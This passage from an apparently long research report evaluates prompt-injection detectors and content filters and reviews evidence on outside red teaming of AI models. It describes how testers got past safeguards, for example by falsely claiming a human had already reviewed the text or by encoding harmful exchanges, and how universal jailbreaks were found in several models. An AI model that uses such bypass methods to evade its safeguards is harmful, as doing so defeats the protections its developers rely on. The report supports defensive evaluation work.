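| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 28.9% |
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 69.1% |
| JasperLS | 4.9% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 97.9% |
| Judge (Qwen, 7 billion parameters) | 14.9% | 57.4% | 54.3% | Not reported |
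| Judge (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% | Not reported |

PIGuard came first on BIPIA but thirteenth of the fifteen detectors on AgentDojo, so a buyer who relied on BIPIA would have chosen one of the worst detectors for tasks like AgentDojo's. Results can differ even between the two agent benchmarks. Prismor did well on AgentDojo and badly on τ-bench, while Sheltron did the reverse.

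Liu used Kendall's τ to measure how well the rankings agreed. This statistic is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For detection, it was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. With only fifteen detectors, neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

The two judges did reasonably well on both agent benchmarks but caught less than Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender. The Llama judge's AgentDojo score is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 27% to 75%, because a few harmless results with high scores make its 1% threshold unstable.

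### False alarms can stop an agent from working

False alarms were more predictable than detection. Detectors that often flagged harmless results on AgentDojo tended to do the same on τ-bench, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.67. PIGuard even gave the highest possible attack score to a banking tool's message "Password updated."

Even a moderate false-alarm rate can block most of an agent's tasks, because a detector may check several results in each task. ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless results, and each task had about 3.5 harmless results. If the false alarms were independent, a task's chance of avoiding one would be 0.699 to the power of 3.5, or about 29%. The detector would block roughly 70% of tasks, which is close to the 69.1% that Liu measured.

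The same calculation gives about 71% for PIGuard, but Liu measured 59.8%. PIGuard's false alarms must have clustered in certain tasks. This lets slightly more tasks finish, but it means that some kinds of work would fail almost every time.

Testing a detector on ordinary text would not have revealed this problem, because ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails. A deployer needs to test detectors on its own agent's tool results, which takes little effort. The shop could record a week of normal operation, remove anything suspicious and run the rest through each detector it is considering. It would learn each one's false-positive rate without writing any attacks.

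Small configuration choices also affect the results. Sheltron accepts a label describing where a piece of text came from. When Liu labelled the τ-bench results "other" instead of "tool result", Sheltron's false-positive rate rose from 4.4% to 85.6%. A deployer that set this option wrongly might conclude that the product was useless.

### How training data affects the scores

PIGuard's developers published their training data, so Liu could check why it did so well on BIPIA. The data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, some with attacks and some without. BIPIA splits its attacks into a training half and a testing half. PIGuard's training data contained 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half and none from the testing half.

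Liu scored detectors only on the testing half, so PIGuard had not memorised the attacks it caught. But the attacks in both halves come from the same source, and BIPIA inserts them into the same kinds of document. PIGuard's 95.1% therefore shows that it can recognise new attacks in familiar kinds of document, which is much easier than recognising them in an agent's records.

PIGuard's training data also allowed a more direct test of this explanation. It contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, without a surrounding tool result. PIGuard did no better on the attacks it had seen in training, catching 52.1% of the tool results that contained them and 55.8% of those that contained unseen attacks.

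Horizon-Labs had the best scores on both agent benchmarks. Liu found no copies of the benchmarks' attacks in its training data, but its developers had trained it on similar material, namely documents and tool results with planted instructions.

Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs have published enough for this kind of audit. Wolf Defender's developers report evaluating it on attacks from AgentDojo, but they have not released its training data. Its AgentDojo score therefore deserves more caution than its τ-bench score. Liu's audit searched only for exact copies, so it would have missed paraphrases.

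The way researchers write test items can favour a product too. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters and general-purpose models. In the first run, a small model from the French developer Mistral scored about 97%, far ahead of the others. A different Mistral model had written some of the test items, and the researchers suspected that the small model was responding to that model's style. After they had an unrelated model reword those items, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

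### Limits of the study

AgentDojo and τ-bench are simulations whose artificial records are tidier than real web pages and long documents, and Liu found that format alone can change the false-positive rate severalfold. Liu also chose where to plant the τ-bench attacks, and other detectors might have done better if the attacks had been elsewhere, such as in customer reviews. The exact percentages are therefore unlikely to hold in a real shop. Findings that appeared on both benchmarks, such as which detectors flag too many harmless results, are more reliable.

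The tests used only attacks fixed in advance. Attackers who adapt to a detector lower its performance, so Liu treats the measured detection rates as upper limits.

All but one of the detectors also missed most of the planted instructions in the BIPIA set that call for an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best detector caught 39%, and none of the others caught more than 20%. Such an attack would be a nuisance to the shop rather than a theft, so missing it may not matter much.

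The study covers only detectors that anyone can download, some after accepting a licence. It does not include the services that companies such as Lakera sell over the internet.

### Other tests find the same instability

Filters for harmful content, such as hate speech or instructions for violence, also perform very differently from one test to another. The table shows how ShieldGemma, a family of free filters from Google, did in three tests published in 2026.

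| Test material | Version of ShieldGemma | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests in 11 categories of harm | 2 billion parameters | 82% | 0% |
| Several public safety benchmarks | 9 billion parameters | 50% | 4% |
| Medical questions | 2 billion parameters | Under 2% | 1.3% |

The first row comes from Waibl and colleagues, the second from *Safety-Flag* (2026) and the third from *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026). *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 filters on the prompts, reasoning and answers of AI models that reason step by step. It found the opposite fault in the ShieldGemma models, which flagged harmless material much more often than they missed harmful material.

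This is partly because a filter may cover only some kinds of harm. In the test by Waibl and colleagues, ShieldGemma caught 58% of requests about weapons such as poisons and pathogens, but none of those about hacking or invading someone's privacy. Its average score therefore depends on how many hacking requests the test includes.

Independent tests have also produced conflicting results on whether dedicated filters are better than general-purpose models. Waibl and colleagues found that the best models of each type caught 93–96% of harmful content, with no significant difference between them, though the dedicated filters were about five times faster. In *Safety-Flag*, general-purpose models wrongly flagged 33% of harmless items on average, compared with 4% to 19% for four dedicated filters. Waibl and colleagues left borderline requests out of their test, which probably made the harmless requests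 easier to recognise.

Waibl and colleagues found that general-purpose models did better on jailbreaks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 15.9% of harmless prompts, but it took more than a second per prompt. Within a model family, newer models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more jailbreaks. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 14.4% of harmless prompts, down from 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, while both caught about 77% of jailbreaks.

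Two university studies of prompt injection also found no single best detector. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared several types of detector on material unlike their training data. Detectors built on modern language models did best overall, but a much simpler one based on the words used was still competitive on a set of harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

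*Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) compared three free tools, LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff, on attempts to make a document assistant reveal its hidden instructions. It rated Vigil best for deployers that need very few false alarms and Rebuff best for average needs.

Unlike most researchers, Gakh and Bahsi first checked that each of their 11,000 attacks worked on the assistant, so any attack a guardrail missed was a real leak. But they used only 1,000 harmless prompts, and harmless prompts far outnumber attacks in real traffic. Summary scores that depend on that ratio would be much worse there.

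### What is known about commercial products

*BELLS-O* is the most informative independent test of commercial products so far. No guardrail vendor helped write it, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave the project a grant. The table compares three commercial services with two free models from the same study.

| Product | What it had to find | Caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
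| Lakera Guard | Harmful requests | 89.6% | 20.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Harmful requests | 74.1% | 2.3% |
| Microsoft Azure's text filter | Harmful requests | 52.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3Guard (free model) | Harmful requests | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Lakera Guard | Jailbreaks | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Lakera Guard | Prompt injection | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| PIGuard (free model) | Prompt injection | 92.1% | 0.3% |

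Lakera Guard caught more jailbreaks and injections than any other system in the study, but it also flagged more than four-fifths of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak test. That figure depends partly on how the researchers defined a false alarm. They wrapped harmless requests in jailbreak language and counted a filter as wrong if it flagged them. A vendor could reasonably argue that a filter should block anything that looks like a jailbreak, since few honest customers write that way.

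This argument does not explain the 20.3% in the first row, where the harmless items were 300 everyday requests that the researchers chose because they were clearly innocent. The prompt-injection result would also cause problems in practice. At the measured rates, if the shop's agent read 10,000 items, 10 of them attacks, Lakera Guard would catch nine or ten of the attacks and raise about 1,440 false alarms, while PIGuard would catch about nine and raise about 30.

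But PIGuard got that score on two public prompt collections, and it did badly on AgentDojo's tool results. The study did not test any of these products inside an agent. It also used Lakera Guard's free tier with the default policy, so a customer who adjusts the settings might get fewer false alarms.

Lakera advertises a far lower false-positive rate of 0.1–0.2% on an internal benchmark, according to *Gate AI* (2026), a paper promoting a rival product. Both figures could be accurate, because the test items and settings differed. A buyer cannot tell from either figure how often the product would interrupt the buyer's customers, especially since sellers choose which benchmarks to advertise.

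*Poly-Guard* (2025), another academic test, adds a little evidence about cloud providers' filters. It tested several filters on violations of rules drawn from the EU's AI Act. It reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a filter catches most violations and most of its alerts are correct. Azure's filter averaged 0.002, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails 0.283 and the free LLM Guard 0.508.

These scores are weak evidence of how well the filters do their usual job. Azure's standard filter is designed to detect material such as hate speech and violence, so it was unlikely to catch breaches of a law on AI. LLM Guard's lead may not mean much either, because a filter that flagged everything would score 0.667 if half of the items were violations, and LLM Guard scored within 0.01 of that on several rules.

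Commercial services are also difficult to compare at the same false-positive rate. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tested four of them on Southeast Asian languages and cultures. OpenAI's service gives a continuous score, but Google's Model Armor returns one of four levels, and Lakera Guard one of five. With so few levels, a tester may be unable to set a threshold that flags exactly 1% of harmless items. For example, one threshold might flag 0.3% of them and the next 6%.

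Commercial testing laboratories have started to cover these products. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) describes a planned comparison and lists 18 products that SecureIQLab considered including. They include Lakera, Model Armor, Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS and products from F5 and HiddenLayer.

The plan has several good features. SecureIQLab would run each product with the vendor's recommended default settings, as many customers do. Eight of the 32 scenarios check for false alarms, with inputs such as a 16-digit number that isn't a payment card or training material that quotes an attack. A vendor cannot withdraw just because its product did badly, and the published results would mark withdrawn products as "Tested, not published".

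In SecureIQLab's test, a product earns full marks for blocking and logging an attack, 75% for blocking it without logging it, and 25% for logging it without blocking it. The test plan excludes standalone firewalls for agents, so it would not cover every product the shop might consider. SecureIQLab says it paid for the test itself, though vendors can buy the right to use their results in marketing.

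The planned publication date was July 20, 2026, but no comparative report appears to be publicly available as of early December. F5 advertises a "security score" of 98.36% from a SecureIQLab test of its AI Guardrails product. A buyer can't tell from a single score like this how many harmless messages the product would block.

Another testing company, NSS Labs, published a white paper in March 2026 that proposes a framework for testing guardrails, with support from F5, Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft, according to IT Brief Australia's *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (2026). The paper does not score individual products. All three supporters sell guardrails, so they have an interest in what the framework measures.

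### Imperfect filters as one layer of defence

Vendors can reply that a filter doesn't have to be perfect, because it is one of several layers of protection. Akinrele and Gowda report that this approach, known as defence in depth, has become standard among major AI companies. A developer trains the model to resist attacks and adds checks on what users type, what tools return and what the model produces. Liu also recommends using a detector to supplement other controls.

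The reply is reasonable, and an imperfect filter can easily be worth its cost. Suppose again that the shop's agent reads 10,000 tool results with 10 attacks among them. Each attack asks for a $400 refund, and the agent would obey half of them. Without a filter, the shop would lose $2,000. A filter that caught 82.2% of the attacks would prevent about four of the five bad refunds and save about $1,640. A clerk would need between five and six hours to check all 108 alerts at three minutes each. If the filter caught only 2.1% of attacks, as PIGuard did on AgentDojo, the shop would save an average of $42, and the clerk would still spend about five hours checking alerts.

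This calculation, like the earlier inbox example, assumes that the filter and the model fail independently. Adding layers helps most when their failures are not strongly correlated, because each layer then catches many of the attacks the others miss.

For example, suppose that two filters each miss 20 of every 100 attacks. If their misses are independent, the second filter catches 16 of the 20 attacks that get past the first, and only 4 get through. If both filters miss exactly the same attacks, all 20 get through, and the second filter adds nothing. For cases in between, the share of attacks that get past both filters is

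m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With a correlation of 0.5, 12 of the 100 attacks get through, three times as many as with independent filters.

Independent tests have found weaknesses that many guardrails share. In *BELLS-O*, 17 of the 19 systems tested on jailbreaks caught fewer than half of the attacks of one type. The other two caught more, but they also flagged most of the harmless prompts written in the same style. A deployer that combined several of the 17 would still be poorly protected against that type of attack. Nearly all of Liu's detectors missed planted instructions that ask for an unrelated task.

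Some detectors complement each other. On BIPIA, Sheltron caught 87% of attacks that try to change how the assistant answers the user's question, but only 16% of one group of attacks planted in programming answers. The Qwen judge caught 1% of the first group and 61% of the second. Using both would catch many more of these attacks than using either alone. But each caught at most 20% of the unrelated-task attacks, so together they could not catch more than 40% of those.

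An extra filter adds false alarms. Two filters that each flag 1% of harmless items would together flag nearly 2% if their false alarms were independent. For the shop, that would mean about 200 false alarms instead of 100. In the worst case, the two filters miss the same attacks but raise different false alarms, so the shop pays for a second filter that stops no additional attacks.

A different kind of control, such as the refund limit described earlier, is less likely to share a filter's weaknesses, but it has to be strict enough to stop the attack. The $500 limit would not stop a fraudulent $400 refund. If the shop required a clerk to approve any refund above $100, it would have a second chance to stop the fraud, but only if the clerk checked the order instead of relying only on the agent's summary of the email.

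A deployer can check how much a second layer adds by running the same attacks through both layers and counting how many get past each one and how many get past both. If each layer misses 20% of the attacks and 4% or 5% get past both, the second layer is probably worth having. If 18% get past both, the money would be better spent on a different kind of control.

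## Does outside red teaming find faults that then get fixed?

Outside testers regularly find serious faults in AI systems, and the largest developers have fixed many of them, sometimes within a day. There is less evidence that the fixes last, and testers who return to a repaired system often find another way to get past its protections. Most of the published evidence comes from government bodies that tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. Much less has been published about what ordinary businesses do with the test reports they buy.

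### From finding a fault to checking the repair

Suppose a tester finds that the shop's agent pays ten claims of $49 without asking for a photograph. The tester has to report the exact messages, the version of the agent and how often the attack worked. The shop then has to fix the fault, perhaps by limiting each customer's total refunds. Finally, someone has to repeat the attack, try variations such as 20 claims of $24, and check that honest customers still get their money.

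The table shows which of these steps the published accounts of six cases cover.

| Testers and system | Found | Reported | Fixed | Retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government, ChatGPT Agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not described |
| UK government, OpenAI's biological safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the testers |
| US and UK governments, Anthropic's jailbreak filters | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No results given |
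| UK government, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Updates made | Final version not verified |
| UK government, GPT-5.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the reported attacks | Yes, and each round found more |
| Private firms, GPT-5.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | By OpenAI, no results given |

### Government testers

The fastest documented fix was to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, studied an early version and then attacked the released one. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. CAISI then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems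 available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

From May 2025 until GPT-5's release in August, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. After each round, OpenAI strengthened its prototypes and UK AISI attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week.

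UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by correcting its policy enforcement or retraining its classifiers. Some of the reported faults had let malicious content enter or leave the product without triggering any moderation.

By the end of testing, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak and set off many alerts while developing it. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who did the same, but it had turned off bans for the tests. The safeguards had improved, though part of the protection depended on OpenAI noticing attackers and banning them before they succeeded.

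Anthropic gave two government bodies, US CAISI and UK AISI, several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters for detecting jailbreaks. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that testers could get past an early filter simply by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the text, a fault Anthropic then patched. Another jailbreak hid harmful exchanges in an encoded form. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response, because a patch would have stopped that one attack but left the underlying weakness.

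Anthropic gives no figures for how well the repaired filters held up. NIST also says the tests led to concrete security improvements at both companies, but refers readers to the companies' own accounts for details.

UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, according to the news site The Decoder. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from verifying the final version.

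UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours, according to OpenAI's safety report for the model, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The jailbroken model appeared to keep its full hacking ability. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak, but UK AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

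OpenAI's own automated search found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 that solved 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, despite the model's safeguards. After OpenAI added more protections, the same attack solved none of those tasks in a retest, but a modified version might still have succeeded.

Repeated testing and repair can make attacks take much more effort, even if it never eliminates them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. Jailbreaking one for certain malicious requests took 40 times as much expert effort as jailbreaking the other. UK AISI has still found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

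The improvements are also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harms. The speaker attributes the difference to companies' investment in preventing a few kinds of misuse. A shop that uses such a model for its refund agent therefore gets little reassurance from the model's resistance to biological misuse.

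### What carries over to commercial testers

Private firms can do much of what the government testers did if developers give them similar access. Four private organisations tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month before its launch. OpenAI let them read the reasoning of its safety monitor and see immediately how its classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI reports that it mitigated, before launch, all the problems they found.

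UK AISI had similar access to the same model and still expected more jailbreaks. A developer can therefore truthfully report that it has dealt with every known fault while skilled testers expect to find others. OpenAI did not publish how many faults the private firms found or how serious they were.

Four private organisations also tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testers found no jailbreak that met the company's severity criteria. OpenAI also retried cyber jailbreaks reported against earlier models, and none produced a qualifying result on ExploitBench, another hacking benchmark. This is evidence that earlier fixes still worked in the new model.

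The firms' clean result is harder to interpret. OpenAI judged jailbreaks by how much forbidden help they unlocked and how much they weakened the model's abilities, so the firms may have found lesser faults. They may also have had less access than the GPT-5.6 testers. OpenAI says it told them what each stage of the safeguards blocked, but does not mention showing them the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI's own searches, which could use the model's reasoning and the internal safety policies, did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits.

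Government testers also bring expertise in national security, which a firm testing a refund agent has little need for. A bigger difference for most commercial work is that the client has to wait for the developer to repair the model. OpenAI and Anthropic can retrain a model or rebuild its filters themselves, while the shop can change its agent's instructions, restrict its tools or buy a different filter.

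### When people disagree about what counts as a fault

A report can also cause disruption if the people who receive it disagree about its importance. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found what the US government treated as a jailbreak in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*. The government lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards against the problem.

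In *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*, Ma (2026) reports that the head of a cybersecurity company disputed that the finding was a jailbreak and said the research was for defence. Defenders and attackers often ask a model for the same thing, such as help finding a weakness in code. A tester and a client can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing before the test which answers count as failures and how serious each would be.

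### Singapore's tests of working applications

Most of the evidence so far concerns models and their safeguards, but Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, launched in February 2025, covered applications that businesses were already using or planned to launch. The AI Verify Foundation, the government-owned non-profit that ran the pilot with its parent agency, says it matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms.

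The rules required an outside firm to run technical tests on the whole application instead of checking whether the deployer had followed the right procedures. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, this is because applications combine a model with other data and software, which creates more places for something to go wrong. For example, a shop's AI agent might read a refund request correctly and still pay the wrong customer because the order database returned an old record.

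How much error a business can accept also depends on the application. An invented answer that would be a nuisance on a staff helpdesk could injure someone in a hospital. Singapore EDB, the country's economic development agency, reported that the organisers concluded human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. This adds to the doubts about tools that rely entirely on an AI judge.

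The pilot showed that outside firms can test a wide range of real applications. It aimed to develop testing methods, improve testing tools and help an assurance market grow, not to measure how many faults deployers fixed or how long the repairs lasted. It led to draft voluntary guidelines on four risks: invented answers, undesirable content, data leaks and attacks. Singapore made the matching scheme permanent in July 2025 as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox (OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026)). Records of repairs and retests from the sandbox would fill a large gap in the evidence on whether deployers fix faults.

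### Public competitions

Competitions let thousands of people attack the same models, which produces far more attempts than a hired team could make. Gray Swan ran one from November 16 to 27, 2026. According to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan's public record of safety tests, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, and 157,308 attempts (2.8%) succeeded.

The 2.8% figure comes from participants who were trying to break the models, so it does not estimate how often ordinary users' messages would produce harmful answers. It is also a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would eventually succeed, because Gray Swan counts each message as an attempt. An attacker who succeeds with the tenth message of a conversation has a success rate of 10% per message but 100% per conversation.

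Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, about 26%, broke any model, and they averaged 133 successes each. A few skilled or persistent people can therefore account for most of the danger, which an average over all participants would not show.

Prizes can increase the count further. In an earlier challenge, Gray Swan split $3,000 per model among those who broke it, which came to $1.74 per success for one model. A rule like that gives someone who finds a working trick a reason to keep reusing it, so the number of successes can be much larger than the number of separate faults.

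The method of judging also affects the total. In a 2025 challenge, an automatic grader judged the entries, and participants could appeal to Gray Swan's staff if they thought it had been too harsh. They had little reason to appeal when it wrongly accepted an attack, so appeals would mostly correct wrongful rejections.

Rates per attempt are more useful for comparing models. In November, they ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL among the 24 models Gray Swan charted. A gap that large probably reflects a real difference in resistance. Small gaps are weaker evidence because participants may have spent more effort on some models than others.

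In other competitions, persistent crowds also found faults in almost every system they attacked. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60,000 of 1.8 million prompt-injection attacks succeeded against agents built with 22 models. In a later competition with more than 400 participants, at least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models, according to NIST.

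Attacks from competitions can also be reused in later tests. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, estimates that 15–50% of attacks also work on other models, so an attack on one company's model can reveal a fault in another's. OpenAI tried 1,810 selected attacks from Gray Swan's competitions on two of its models. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, and 8.5% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. People who could adapt their attacks to Astra would probably have succeeded more often.

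### What a clean test cannot rule out

Suppose a firm sends the shop's agent 1,000 emails chosen at random from its normal traffic, and the agent handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The highest failure rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

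A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of clean tests. A service that handles 100,000 requests a day could pass this test and still fail 300 times a day. The true number might be much lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. To be equally confident of no more than one failure a day on average, the firm would need about 300,000 clean tests.

The calculation assumes that each test adds new information. If the 1,000 emails were 50 rewordings of each of 20 messages, and the agent treated all rewordings of the same message alike, the firm would in effect have run only 20 tests. The failure rate could then be as high as 14%.

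The same arithmetic applies to retests. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time and the shop's repair does nothing. Ten attempts in a row would still fail about 60% of the time, and a tester who stopped there would wrongly report that the repair worked. The tester would need 59 failed attempts in a row to be 95% confident that the attack's success rate had fallen below 5%.

Attackers make the problem worse because they do not choose messages at random. If one email in a million contains wording that makes the agent pay a false claim, a random test of 1,000 emails would almost certainly miss it, and honest customers sending 100,000 emails a day would trigger it about once every ten days. But a fraudster who discovers the wording can send it 500 times the next day and sell it to others. The agent could fail on nearly all of those emails, even though it fails on only one in a million in normal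 traffic.

Skilled red teamers search for weaknesses as attackers do, so 1,000 failed attempts by experts are more reassuring about attackers than 1,000 random emails. But the formula no longer applies, because the experts' attempts are not a random sample. Their result shows roughly how much effort failed to break the system. A report that gives the testers' hours, access and methods is therefore more useful than one that gives only a percentage.

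### Is red teaming security theatre?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer and colleagues reviewed how companies and researchers were using red teaming. They found that its purpose was often vague, and that exercises differed widely in what people tested, how they tested it and what decisions followed. They accepted that companies might use red teaming effectively in private, but argued that presenting it as the answer to every risk came close to security theatre, meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them.

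Zou argues that tests whose attacks never adapt create a false sense of security. Anthropic reports that testers who had deep access and worked with its staff over a long period found more complex faults than they could in a single evaluation. It also uses public bug bounties, which pay anyone who reports a fault, to collect a wider variety of attacks than a small expert team would think of.

The best work since 2024 answers several of the criticisms. The private firms testing GPT-5.6 had a defined target (universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity and biology) and written criteria for success. They attacked the model together with its safeguards, and OpenAI changed the system in response. Anthropic's redesign is even stronger evidence against the criticism that red teaming is theatre, because a company that wanted only reassurance could have patched just the single attack.

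The criticism still applies to tests that change nothing, such as one the shop commissions to win a contract and then ignores. It also applies to public claims that outsiders cannot check. The developers themselves reported most of the repairs described here and chose which details to include. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information verify such claims.

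## Do organisations that use outside tools have fewer incidents?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of incident rates between organisations that use outside AI safety tools and similar organisations that don't. As of early December 2026, searches of the preprint server arXiv found laboratory tests, but no randomised trial, staggered rollout or before-and-after study in real use. Web searches found surveys that link incidents to other controls, such as limits on what an AI system can access, but none that isolates the effect of guardrails or red teaming supplied by outside firms. The searches did not cover vendors' own case studies or insurers' claims reports, so a comparison may exist there.

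The indirect evidence makes it plausible that some tools prevent some incidents, but gives no reliable estimate of how many.

### Laboratory tests with and without a guardrail

Researchers can give a model the same tasks with and without a guardrail, so any large difference in the results comes from the guardrail. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a language model with and without a filter called Jev in front of it, using 720 harmful prompts from two public collections. The model answered 73.2% of these prompts without the filter and 2.4% with it. The filter also increased refusals of safe prompts from 1.2% to 10.8%.

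*RAIL Guard* (2026) covers agents that use tools, with 1,600 runs for each setup. Without a guardrail, the agents took unsafe actions in 10.6% of runs. A guardrail that checked only text lowered this to 8.1%, a difference that might be due to chance. Checking each planned action before it ran produced a statistically significant reduction, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. The better check may depend on the model, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 2.4% of runs with the text check and 6.8% with the action check.

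*AIR* (2026) tested a system that wrote new guardrail rules after incidents in simulated tasks. A coding agent had 54 incidents in the first round, 6 in the second and none in the third. The tasks in later rounds were similar in structure to the earlier ones, which made the rules easier to apply.

These experiments show that guardrails can change what an AI system does, but none took place in a working business, where attackers change their methods and busy staff have to deal with the alerts.

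### Vendor case studies

Vendor case studies describe real customers, but a count of blocked attacks can overstate the harm prevented, as in the earlier inbox example.

The Jev test shows roughly how much such a count can exaggerate. With the filter in place, 703 of the 720 harmful prompts got no answer. Without it, the model had already refused 193, so the filter reduced the number of answers by only 510. A vendor that counted every blocked prompt as a prevented answer could overstate the number prevented by up to 193.

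Repeated attempts can inflate the count further. If a fraudster sends the shop's agent the same email 300 times, the filter may record 300 blocked attacks, although without the filter the shop would probably have noticed the fraud after the first few refunds.

The shop could learn more by replaying a random sample of the blocked emails to a test copy of its agent with the filter turned off. If 20 out of 100 produced a bad refund, roughly a fifth of the blocks prevented one. The shop would still have to search its refund records for attacks that the filter missed.

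### Surveys of companies that suffered a breach

The 2026 edition of IBM's annual data breach study, researched by the Ponemon Institute, covers 602 organisations, all of which had suffered a breach. According to IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), about one in five had a breach involving an AI model or application. Of those, 92% lacked proper access controls, which limit who can use the AI and what they can reach. Only 40% of the whole sample used access controls on AI models and data.

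If "access controls" meant the same thing in both questions, these figures imply that about 4% of the organisations with controls had an AI-related breach, compared with about 32% of those without.

That difference could arise even if the controls did nothing, because the sample leaves out every organisation that avoided a breach. Suppose 1,000 large banks have access controls on their AI and 1,000 small shops do not. Both groups have the same number of AI breaches, but criminals attack the banks' other systems more often. For simplicity, each affected organisation has one breach:

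| | Banks with controls | Shops without controls |
|---|---|---|
| All organisations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AI-related breaches | 20 | 20 |
| Other breaches | 180 | 40 |
| AI-related share of breaches | 10% | 33% |

In a survey of only the breached organisations, AI breaches would be more than three times as common among those without controls, even though a survey of all 2,000 organisations would show no difference.

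IBM's figure on red teaming is hard to use because of the same gap in the sample, which has no organisations without a breach. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a trade publication's close reading of the study, reports that 25% of the breached organisations used red teaming to govern their AI, up from 22% the year before. Red teaming would be associated with fewer breaches if, say, 40% of similar organisations without a breach also used it, but with more breaches if only 10% did. The figure also does not separate outside testers from staff.

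Other figures in the study cover the cost of each breach, not the number of breaches. Breaches averaged $4 million at organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security work, compared with $5.93 million at those that used none. IBM credits the technology with the saving, but ComplexDiscovery points out that the study did not control for how mature each organisation's security programme was. An organisation with skilled staff and good backups may buy more automation and also recover faster. These tools also use AI to defend computer systems, which is different from protecting the AI itself.

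IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) covers only organisations that had a breach, so it is useful for learning what they lacked but can't support its statement that ungoverned AI systems are "more likely to be breached". The researchers chose the sample by judgement, and the organisations described their own controls. IBM also sells some of the security products that the findings favour.

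### Surveys that include companies without incidents

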